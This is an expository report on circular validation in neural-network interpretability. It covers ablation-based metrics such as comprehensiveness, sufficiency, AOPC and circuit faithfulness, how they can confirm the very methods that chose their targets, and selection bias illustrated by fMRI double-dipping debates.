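# Circular validation in interpretability: when ablation tests confirm the method that chose their targets

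## What does an ablation test measure, and when is it circular?

Circular validation means checking an explanation with a test it would pass whether or not it was right. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks reach their outputs, often explain an output by claiming that certain words, pixels or internal parts of the network mattered for it. They usually check the claim by ablation, which means removing those elements, or everything else, and measuring how the output changes. This is often a good experiment, but it becomes circular when the method that picked the elements has too much in common with the test that confirms them.

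### Scores without an answer key

An attribution method takes a model and an input and gives each input feature a score, so a 20-word sentence gets 20 scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes these scores as a division of credit or blame for the prediction. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Occlusion deletes one word at a time and records the change in the output. LIME fits a linear model to the network's behaviour on many altered copies of the input and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores.

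The methods disagree substantially. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They think the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method makes its own assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

Researchers can't check an explanation against a correct label, as they can a prediction, because nobody specified how the network should do its job. Training found the weights, and the reasoning they carry out is what an explanation should uncover. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call the evaluation of explanations "fundamentally ill-posed" for this reason. Researchers instead test a consequence of the explanation. If a feature is important, changing it should change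 the output a great deal.

### Necessity and sufficiency

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) turned this principle into a procedure for images. An attribution method ranks the regions of an image, each a square of 9 by 9 pixels. The researcher overwrites the regions with random values in ranked order, starting with the top-ranked one, and records the classifier's score after each step. If the ranking puts the important regions first, the score falls early.

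For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, split the idea into two measurements. Let f(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its original answer on input x, and let R be the set of words that the method ranks highest. Then:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Comprehensiveness tests necessity by removing the top words and measuring how far the output falls. Sufficiency keeps only the top words and measures the gap that remains. The scores are easy to misread because a set of words that suffices perfectly has a sufficiency score of zero. This report uses the original convention, in which **high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good**. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident after losing the words that supposedly drove its answer.

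Both scores depend on how many words go into R, so researchers average over several sizes. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. Zhou and Shah remove the words one by one until none of the L words is left:

AOPC = 1/(L+1) × the sum, for l = 0 to L, of [f(x) − f(x without its top l words)]

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", Samek and colleagues' name for the image version. The averaged sufficiency score has the same form, but its second term is f(top l words alone).

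The two tests can give opposite results for the same true claim, as a toy model shows. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a sentence contains "great" or "superb", and 0 otherwise, and its input is "a great superb film". Unlike in most cases, we know the true explanation because the rule is the whole model. Both words matter, and either is enough for an output of 1. If we test the claim that "great" matters by deleting it, the output stays at 1 because "superb" remains, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst score and the one an irrelevant word would get. Keeping only "great" also gives an output of 1, so sufficiency is 0, which is the best score.

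Averaging over sizes repairs some of this. Here are the averaged scores for three rankings of the four words:

| Ranking, most important first | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| great, superb, a, film | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| great, a, film, superb | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| a, film, great, superb | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Only the first ranking is right. The second wrongly puts "superb" last, but it gets the same sufficiency score as the first because a good score requires only one good word at the top. Comprehensiveness distinguishes these two rankings, but it gives the second the same score as the third, which is much worse.

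If the rule required both words, the results for a single word would be reversed. Deleting either word would bring the output to 0, and neither word alone would restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, work through both cases, an OR gate and an AND gate, for the internal parts of a network. They conclude that tests of necessity and sufficiency are usually not complements, and that passing one does not imply passing the other.

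### The same tests inside the network

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position separately. An edge connects the output of one component to the input of a later one. A circuit is a small subset of these components and edges that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour.

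Unlike a word in the input, an attention head can't simply be deleted, because later layers still add up whatever arrives from its slot. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a component's output has no null value, so the experimenter has to replace it with something. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a sample of inputs, and resample ablation with its output on a different input. Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, the general term for copying activations from one run of the model into another.

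*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model, though it may look like the neutral choice. How much the choice matters depends on the experiment. In the necessity measurement of *Through the Looking Glass*, removing the same components under all three conventions changed the same predictions to within seven percentage points. The way an ablation is coded can also determine the result. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026) compares two ways of coding zero ablation of a single head on a copying task, a naive version and a corrected one that intervenes before the layer's output projection. The head effects measured with the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two resulting lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

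The best-known circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured the logit difference, the margin by which the model's raw score for the right name exceeds its score for the other name. In the full model it averaged 3.56. They then mean-ablated every head outside a circuit of 26, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The margin came within 0.46 of the full model's, which they report as 87% of its performance. Circuit researchers call this kind of sufficiency result faithfulness, and when it is given as a percentage, higher means more faithful.

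GPT-2 small contains something close to the toy model. Wang and colleagues identified three "Name Mover Heads" that copy the answer to the output. Knocking out all three at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads that had been nearly inactive compensated. They also tried a simpler circuit without these backup heads. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, smaller than the 26-head circuit's, even though it left out parts they had good reason to include.

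Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why we should expect this. The smallest set of edges with the best faithfulness contains only one edge from each OR gate, and it can be any of them. A search for a small, faithful circuit therefore favors dropping the other edges, which act as backups.

An ablation result measures the effect of one particular replacement on one metric over one set of prompts. Similarly, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablating a circuit shows that the intervention changes behaviour on the prompts tested, but does not yet show that the behaviour is located only there.

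### Circularity as a matter of likelihoods

A good score supports an explanation only if it is more probable when the explanation is right than when it is wrong. This is an instance of the law of likelihood. In the notation of Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), data x support hypothesis H1 over H0 if and only if Pr(x; H1) > Pr(x; H0). As the title suggests, that post rejects the law as an account of evidence. At the other end of the debate is likelihoodism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes as the view that statisticians should concern themselves only with comparisons of this kind. Diagnosing circularity does not require settling the dispute. It requires one ratio:

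Pr(good score, if the explanation is right) ÷ Pr(good score, if the explanation is wrong)

Suppose a researcher initially thinks an explanation is as likely to be right as wrong. If right explanations get a good score 95% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, a good score should raise the researcher's confidence from 50% to about 90%. If wrong ones get a good score 90% of the time, the same published score should raise it only to about 51%.

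Applying occlusion to "a great superb film" in the toy model gives an extreme example. Deleting any single word leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives all four words a score of zero, wrongly implying that no word matters. Validating these scores by deleting words one at a time must give an exact match and a ratio of 1, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the scores.

A ratio near 1 shows that validation is circular only if the ratio is near 1 because of something the test shares with the attribution method. Sufficiency, for example, gives the first two rankings in the table similar scores because of what it measures, not because it overlaps with the method. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* describes another case without circularity, in which a model's accuracy is already at the floor and an ablation cannot lower it further.

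The ratio also depends on what "wrong" means. A test might easily distinguish a correct circuit from a random set of heads, which is what a random baseline checks, yet fail to distinguish it from the kind of wrong circuit that the method tends to produce. Circularity concerns the second comparison, which papers rarely spell out. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers for a related omission: treating a validation score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions this requires. Five did this outright and three in part. The other two, both critiques of method, kept the score and the claim separate. Lin and Liu acknowledge that ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common the omission is, and they audited disclosure, not circularity. Still, readers cannot estimate the ratio without knowing the assumptions.

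### Following the method's own order is not the fault

A test of a ranking has to remove features in the order the method supplies, though this may seem suspicious. The ranking implies that removing its top entries will damage the output more than removing others, and the only way to find that claim false is to remove those entries.

The claim sometimes turns out false. When Samek and colleagues tested gradient-based heatmaps on SUN397, a set of scene photographs, ablating parts of the image in the heatmap's order lowered the classifier's score less than ablating them in a random order. Their preferred method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score backwards through the network under a conservation rule. They argued that this method gained no artificial advantage because the test does not use the rule. This is the right sort of defence, but it covers only one of the ways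 a method and a test can overlap.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the edges of four language models with EAP-IG, a gradient-based estimate of each edge's importance, and then ablates them from the top down. After 20 edges are ablated, faithfulness is below 0.1 in all four models, which the paper takes as a sign of a compact necessary core. The top-down order is fine, but the test may be circular because it replaces activations from clean inputs with activations from corrupted ones, within the same framework used to discover the circuits.

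### Four things a method and its test can share

In the animacy study, the method that chose the targets and the test used to validate them overlap in the operation they use. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) uses "validation circularity" for the strict version, in which the ablation experiments that found a circuit are also used to validate it. Overlap comes in degrees. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, typically one component at a time on narrowly varied prompts, from confirmatory patching, which replaces many components at once on a wide range of prompts. Both copy activations between runs, but an explanation found by exploratory patching could still fail the confirmatory test, so the confirmation has some value.

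The selection method and the ablation test can also use the same data. If researchers measure the effect of each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on a few dozen prompts, some heads will look important partly by luck. Measuring those heads again on the same prompts reproduces the luck along with any real effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* therefore calls for matched controls on data that was not used to choose the heads.

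**The objective** is the quantity that a search tries to improve. Chen and colleagues state the goal of standard circuit discovery as finding, among circuits of a permitted size, the one that minimises the distance D between the circuit's output and the full model's. The faithfulness score later used to validate the circuit is the same distance D. A low score therefore shows that the search worked, but it doesn't establish that the circuit is the mechanism the model uses, as the OR gates show.

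Finally, the selection method and the ablation test can both pick up the same **artefact of removal**, a change in the output caused by the act of removing something rather than by the loss of what it contributed. A sentence with words missing, or a layer that receives zeros where it never did in training, is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the model learned to handle. If a method ranks parts by how badly such a disturbance affects the model, a test that causes the same disturbance will confirm the ranking.

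*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) partly defends mean ablation, arguing that it is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is because pushing a model into unnatural states should harm its performance far more often than help it. This argument is fair for a sufficiency test, where a drop in performance counts against the circuit, but in a necessity test a drop counts in the circuit's favour, so the same disturbance improves the score.

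## When does the test repeat the calculation that produced the explanation?

A test overlaps most with the method it evaluates when its metric is itself an attribution method. The test then compares one method's scores with another's, so methods that resemble the metric do well whether or not they describe the network correctly.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about AOPC, the averaged deletion score. If we restrict AOPC to the top-ranked word, it equals f(x) − f(x without the top word), which is the score that occlusion, also called leave-one-out (LOO), assigns to that word. Any method that ranks the same word first as occlusion therefore gets the best possible score, and a method that ranks a different word first scores lower, even if occlusion is wrong.

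The test repeats the calculation exactly only when it deletes a single word. Deleting four words together can have an effect that no single deletion predicts, so for longer lists we should expect the test to favour similar methods but not guarantee that they win.

### Each method wins under its own operation

Ju and colleagues looked for this bias in a sentiment classifier. They built it on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and trained it on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They compared three attribution methods:

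- LOO simply deletes a word.
- Marg swaps the word for others that BERT rates as likely in that position, and averages the output over them.
- HEDGE keeps a word or phrase, overwrites the rest of the sentence with a padding marker, and measures how far the prediction lies from the decision boundary.

They then scored all three methods with metrics that alter the sentence differently. In the table, AUC is the area under the curve of the model's probability as the alterations add up.

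| What the metric does | Measure | LOO | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes top-ranked words | AOPC (high is good) | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Deletes top-ranked words | AUC (low is good) | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replaces top-ranked words using BERT | AOPC (high is good) | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replaces top-ranked words using BERT | AUC (low is good) | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
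| Pads the unimportant words | AOPC (high is good) | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
| Pads the unimportant words | AUC (high is good) | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

Each method outperforms the others on the metrics that work most like it does. HEDGE comes last on the first four measures and first on the last two, and Ju and colleagues designed those two to favour it. They conclude that researchers should not use such metrics to compare attribution methods at all. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one classifier and one dataset, and some of the margins are small.

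The result for Marg also holds elsewhere. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on SST-2 and on e-SNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On e-SNLI, Marg's area under the curve was 0.282 when the metric replaced words using BERT, against 0.333 for plain occlusion (lower is better). When the metric deleted words, Marg scored 0.391 and occlusion 0.251. The paper that introduced Marg reported only the BERT-replacement metric and did not include plain deletion among its baselines, so its claim that Marg was better rested on a test that used Marg's own operation.

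Pham and colleagues also identify an error in Marg. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Marg's average over replacements is therefore almost entirely the classifier's original output and can differ from it by at most 0.0003, so "hot" gets a score near zero however heavily the classifier relies on it. A metric that also replaces words using BERT can't expose this mistake, because BERT will nearly always put "hot" back.

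Rankings can also change without any such overlap. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) scored three methods on images of handwritten digits, once by overwriting pixels with random noise and once by blurring them. With blurring instead of noise, layer-wise relevance propagation moved from last place to first, and its score improved from 25.19 to 19.31 (lower is better). That method uses neither noise nor blur, so the reversal is not evidence of circularity, but researchers could exploit this sensitivity to manipulate the result. Wickstrøm and colleagues formulate the manipulation as an optimisation problem in which the researcher chooses, from the settings reviewers would accept, the one that maximises the favoured method's score minus the sum of its rivals' scores. To guard against this, they propose ranking methods across many settings instead of one.

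### Solvable metrics

Zhou and Shah start from the same observation and draw nearly the opposite conclusion. If a metric really measures the quality of an explanation, they ask, why not search directly for the explanation that scores best on it? They say that an explanation e* **solves** a metric m on input x if

m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible explanation e,

where an explanation is any list of L numbers, one for each word, and higher values of m are better.

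Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion, which scores each word by how much the output drops when that word is removed, achieves the best possible score on two metrics already in use. The first, the decision-flip rate, is how often removing the top-ranked word changes the model's answer. The second, deletion rank correlation, is the Spearman correlation between the explanation's scores and the drops in output when each word is removed separately. It is 1 if both put the words in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

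Let dᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i). Occlusion's score for word i is dᵢ by definition, so the rank correlation compares the list of drops with itself. It therefore equals 1, the highest possible value, unless all the drops are equal, in which case it is undefined. For the decision flip, suppose there are two classes, so that the answer changes when f falls below 0.5. Removing word i changes f to f(x) − dᵢ. If removing some single word brings f below 0.5, then removing the word occlusion ranks first does too, because that word has the largest dᵢ.

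The second half of the proof fails with three or more classes. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Removing one word changes these to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and removing a different word changes them to 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10. The first removal lowers the first class's probability more, but only the second changes the predicted class. Zhou and Shah's experiments use two classes, so this problem does not affect them.

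A correlation of 1 can mean little. For example, suppose a model's probability of "positive" is 0.05, plus 0.90 if the review contains "great" or "superb" or both, plus 0.02 if it contains "film". The review "great superb film" then gets 0.97.

| Word removed | Output | Occlusion's score | Drop measured by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

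The last two columns are the same calculation, so their rank correlation is 1, even though occlusion ranks "film" as the most important word in the review. A sensible explanation would give "great" and "superb" equal credit and "film" much less, but its rank correlation would be −1, the worst possible score.

Zhou and Shah acknowledge this problem with redundant words. Averaged comprehensiveness avoids much of it, since the order "great, superb, film" scores 0.455 and occlusion's order scores 0.24. They therefore try to find explanations that optimize comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead.

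### Searching for the best score

They combine the two metrics into one by subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness. The f(x) terms cancel, and the difference is the average, over l = 0 to L, of

f(top l words alone) − f(x without its top l words).

Only the order of the words affects this number. A sentence of 19 words, the average in their data, has about 10¹⁷ possible orders, too many to try. But each term depends only on which words are in the top l, so a program can score a ranking before it is complete. This allows a beam search, which builds many rankings at once and keeps the most promising. With "great superb film" and a beam that keeps only one ranking, it works as follows:

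1. Try each word in first place. "Great" scores 0.95 − 0.97 = −0.02, and so does "superb". "Film" scores 0.07 − 0.95 = −0.88.
2. Keep the best partial ranking. Two are tied here, so keep "great".
3. Try each remaining word in second place and add the new term. "Great, superb" adds 0.95 − 0.07 = 0.88, for a total of 0.86. "Great, film" adds only 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02, for a total of 0.
4. Keep the better one and continue until every word has a place.

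The terms for l = 0 and l = 3 cancel, so the final score is 0.86 ÷ 4 = 0.215. Occlusion's order scores −0.215. In their actual search, Zhou and Shah kept 100 partial rankings at each step. This search can still miss the best order, because it may discard a ranking that starts badly and ends well. They then converted the ranks to numbers and shifted them so that, as far as possible, words that counted against the prediction had negative scores.

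They tested the result, which they call E*, on a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. SHAP, one of the comparison methods, estimates a word's average contribution over many combinations of the other words.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Difference (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E* | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
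| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

E* took 4.37 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME. A search that kept only one ranking took 0.38 seconds and still reached a difference of 0.697. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts these metrics as measures of quality has no reason to avoid the search.

E*'s first place is no evidence that it explains the model better than LIME does, because the search that produced E* maximized this same metric. The other rows are more informative. LIME, which doesn't use the metric, comes within 0.071 of E*'s score. Occlusion, which no method can beat on the two single-word metrics, scores 0.251 below E*.

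### Does a solved metric still measure anything?

The obvious worry is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah checked for this in several ways.

E* did reasonably well on metrics that Zhou and Shah had not optimised it for. With E*'s ranking, the fewest words had to be removed to change the model's decision, 25.2% on average against 28.1% for LIME. Its decision-flip rate of 25.0% was close to occlusion's 26.4%. Its rank correlation was 0.438, below LIME's 0.527 and far below the 1 that occlusion gets automatically. The random explanation came first on a fourth metric, which adds words back from least to most important and checks that the output rises steadily. Zhou and Shah argue that this metric is broken, because words that count against the prediction go in first and should push the output down. They also added increasing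 amounts of noise to the rankings, reasoning that a ranking's scores would drop quickly if it exploited the model's unusual reactions to particular word combinations. E*'s scores dropped slightly faster than the others' on some metrics but stayed competitive.

All of these checks delete words from the same sentences and run the same model, so they can't rule out a fault that comes from deletion itself. A test by Zhou and Shah comes closer to ruling this out. They randomised the training labels, so that the original words predicted nothing, and planted words that matched the new labels. A model can then predict well only by using the planted words, and a good explanation should rank those words highest. The explainer can't optimise its score directly, because it isn't given a list of the planted words.

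When the planted cue was a single word, E*, LIME and occlusion all found it every time. When it was a whole sentence added to only one class, E* had the best precision, with 92% of the planted words among its top-ranked words, against 84% for LIME. Zhou and Shah attribute this to the close match between that set-up and the metrics E* optimises. When both classes had planted sentences, E* scored 67% and LIME 72%. When the cues were small substitutions such as "a" for "the", SHAP did better. Overall, E* did about as well as LIME, which suggests that optimisation did not ruin the explanations. But its lead of 0.071 on the target metric did not make it generally better at finding words the model was known to use.

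Optimising image heatmaps for one metric can make them score much worse on another. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised the insertion score, which starts from a blank image and adds pixels in ranked order. The score is high if the classifier recognises the original object early. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their optimiser reached 0.849 with the classifier ResNet50, while the best standard method reached 0.566. But the same heatmaps scored 0.207 on deletion, where lower is better, which was worse than those from every other method in the comparison.

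The optimiser had also found ways to produce the label without the object. Starting from completely black images, it got the classifier to predict the requested category for 97.1% of targets. Next, Zhang and McMillan identified the internal channels that mattered most to the prediction on the original image, set them to zero, and repeated the insertion test. The optimised heatmaps kept 82% of their score, while those of the other methods in this test kept 38% to 46%. The optimised images were apparently reaching the right answer through other parts of the network. (Setting channels to zero is itself an unnatural intervention, and Zhang and McMillan treat this figure as a way of ranking methods, not of certifying them.)

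These findings are compatible with Zhou and Shah's. Zhou and Shah's search could only reorder about 19 whole words, and it had to do well on both necessity and sufficiency. Zhang and McMillan's optimiser could fade individual pixels in and out, and it optimised only insertion. When Zhang and McMillan blocked any step that pushed the network's activations further from their values on the original image, insertion fell to 0.590, which was still above the standard methods. Deletion improved to 0.121, and the black images stopped working. How far we can trust an optimised explanation seems to depend heavily on how much freedom the optimiser has.

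### Any explanation method can become a metric

Solving a metric turns an evaluation into a definition of an explanation. Zhou and Shah point out that the reverse is just as easy. Let d(x) be the explanation that some method gives for input x, and define

m(x, e) = −‖e − d(x)‖,

the negative distance between the explanation being tested and that method's own. The method gets a perfect score of 0, and everything else does worse. They call this two-way traffic the **definition–evaluation duality**. Nobody would publish such a metric for LIME, and Zhou and Shah say the attempt would sound "trivial yet unjustifiable at the same time". But deletion rank correlation comes close to being this metric for occlusion, and researchers did publish that.

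Completeness is another case. An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, such as an empty text. Some researchers test faithfulness by checking this property. Sarpong and Commey note that methods that satisfy completeness "pass trivially". Exact Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, provably satisfy it for any network. The test is also very weak because it checks only the total. For "great superb film", the scores must add up to 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92, so an explanation that gives all 0.92 to "film" passes.

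Infidelity, a metric introduced by Yeh and colleagues, has a solution that needs no search. It alters the input by random amounts I, uses the scores φ to predict each change in the output, and averages the squared errors of those predictions. Sarpong and Commey give the explanation that minimises it:

φ* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

This is ordinary least-squares regression of the output changes on the alterations. If we code each word as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and remove one word at a time, the solution is again occlusion, with an infidelity of zero.

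The duality also has a practical use. In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan application must state its principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing them with Baseline Shapley. This method divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among factors such as credit history, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, worked backwards from this procedure to a metric that ranks notices of a given length exactly as the procedure does. The metric replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and checks whether the score changes more when the group contains more of the factors named in the notice. The procedure's own notices necessarily rank first, so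 the metric cannot validate them. But it makes explicit what they claim, so a regulator can ask whether this reference applicant and these combinations of factors are the right ones for explaining a refusal.

### What a solved metric does establish

A high score on a solved metric is still a true measurement. If E* has a comprehensiveness of 0.740, then deleting words in that order lowers this classifier's probability by 0.740 on average. The score measures how the model responds to deleted words. The reasoning becomes circular when we use the score as evidence for a broader claim, such as that the model relied on those words when it read the intact sentence.

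Shanklin and colleagues argue that explanations leave this broader claim unstated, and that each metric tests a different version of it. A highlighted set of words might mean that the prediction depends on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to support it, which sufficiency tests. A list of scores might be meant to predict how the output will change, which infidelity tests. They prove that any two of these three metrics can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. On this view, the metrics measure different things, and solving one of them settles only the claim it tests.

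*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution's faithfulness relative to a model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. The definition has two conditions. "Agreement" requires the scores to predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and "validity" requires the model to have been trained on the altered inputs or explicitly regularised for them. When the intervention is deleting a single word, occlusion automatically satisfies agreement perfectly, so only validity is in doubt. An ordinary classifier that has never trained on sentences with missing words fails that condition. A metric that runs the model on altered inputs cannot check validity, so a wrapper that changes how the model handles those inputs can inflate the metric's scores.

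### Training an explainer on the metric

Researchers now optimise these metrics openly. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to produce heatmaps for an image classifier, using the deletion score minus the insertion score as the main training loss. Both scores depend on sorting the pixels, which gives no usable gradient for training, so they replaced the sort with a smooth approximation. They warn that an explainer working pixel by pixel could exploit fine-grained artefacts, the kind of failure that Zhang and McMillan found. They therefore ranked whole squares of the image, varied the size and position of the squares, and penalised isolated peaks.

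On 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a vision transformer, the explainer had a deletion score of 0.138, slightly better than the 0.142 of TIS, the strongest rival on that metric. Its insertion score was 0.611, worse than TIS's 0.638. An optional refinement adjusts the explainer for three more steps on each test image, using the same loss. This improved the scores to 0.122 and 0.649, the best in the comparison on both metrics. The refined scores are more circular, because the refinement optimises the explanation of each image just before that explanation is scored. Circuit searches are similarly circular when they minimise the distance they later report as faithfulness.

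Schinagl and colleagues added three evaluations to show that their results were not "mere artefacts of the optimization objective", all using the explainer without refinement:

- MAS, a version of insertion and deletion that also takes the size of the scores into account. The explainer got 0.471, behind the 0.497 of MDA, another method that optimises the metrics, but well ahead of TIS at 0.230.
- ROAD, which fills removed regions with a noisy estimate instead of a blank. The explainer came first with 0.555, against 0.543 for TIS.
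- A comparison with outlines of the objects in the photographs. The explainer's average precision was 0.790, level with MDA's 0.796 and above TIS's 0.705.

MAS and ROAD still remove image regions in ranked order and measure the output, so they test whether the result holds with a different formula or a different way of filling the removed regions, but not with a different approach. Comparing the explanation with object outlines requires no removal, but the outlines show where the object is, and a classifier may rely on something else.

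The most independent evidence is in their appendix. They retrained the classifier on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, and its accuracy on sunglasses marked this way rose to 100%. The explainer, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted the usual features of the class. Over a few refinement steps, optimising the metric moved its heatmaps to the circle, which the researchers knew the classifier had learned to use because they had put it there. They show this with example images but don't give a success rate.

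## What goes wrong when parts are selected and tested on the same data?

When a method and its test use the same data, any luck that helped a part get selected also improves its test result. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate selection bias, or the winner's curse.

### 144 heads that do nothing

Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads has any effect on some task. A researcher who ablates each head on 100 prompts will still get 144 different estimates, because any sample of prompts is a little unrepresentative. Suppose also that the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error, which will serve as the unit.

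We can simulate this by drawing 144 random numbers from a standard normal distribution and keeping the five largest. Over many repetitions, the five average about 2.6, 2.3, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, for an overall mean of about 2.2. If we draw 144 new numbers after each selection, those in the same five positions average zero over the repetitions.

If the five selected heads had been named in advance, their mean would have a standard error of 1/√5, or about 0.45, so a mean of 2.2 would be almost five standard errors above zero. A researcher who forgot about the selection would report a p-value below one in a million.

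The bias matters less when the heads really do differ. Suppose the true effects are also normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation τ, and the noise has standard deviation σ. On fresh data, the selected heads keep on average this fraction of their measured effect:

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The same fraction is the expected correlation between two independent sets of measurements of all the heads, which a researcher can check.

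| Spread of true effects (in standard errors) | Correlation between two data sets | Top five on the selection data | Same five on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 6.1 |

### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued about this problem in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in tens or hundreds of thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers usually pick a few interesting voxels to analyse further, much as circuit researchers pick a few heads. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against "double dipping", which means using the same data to select the voxels and to analyse them.

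Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated this with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They selected voxels that responded differently in any two conditions, then trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It classified both the judgement and the kind of object with over 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%. When they ran the same analysis on random numbers, the accuracy was just as high.

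Although the classifier never trained on its test runs, the voxels were chosen using all the runs, including the test runs. When the voxels were chosen using only independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. Accuracy at identifying the judgement from the real scans also fell to chance, so that finding had come entirely from the selection. The finding for the kind of object was real but exaggerated, since accuracy fell to about 75% but was still significant.

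Selecting a part that really is involved doesn't prevent the bias. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located it by comparing A with D, using a strict threshold, and then compared A with B in the same data. Since the region's true activity didn't differ between A and B, a test at the 5% level should have given about 5 false positives in 100 simulations. It gave 20, because voxels were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their measured activity in condition A.

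Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. At least 42% contained an analysis of this kind, and another 14% gave too little information to tell. They did not think that the main claims of all these papers were wrong, since the distortion could be small or affect a side result.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed the problem because some published correlations looked too high. One study reported a correlation of 0.96 between people's proneness to anxiety and their brain's response to angry speech. Even if the underlying traits were perfectly correlated, the expected correlation between two noisy measures of them would be only the square root of the product of the measures' reliabilities, which is about 0.75 for plausible reliabilities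 of 0.8 and 0.7.

Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 such articles how they had calculated their correlations, and received answers about 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. To show the problem with this, Vul's team searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found a set whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska.

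### Finding an effect and measuring its size

Some neuroscientists thought this criticism went too far. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) defends searching the whole brain as a valid one-step way to find regions with reliable correlations. Nichols and Poline (2009), in their *Commentary on Vul et al.*, call the argument overstated and note that the field already knew it had to account for multiple tests.

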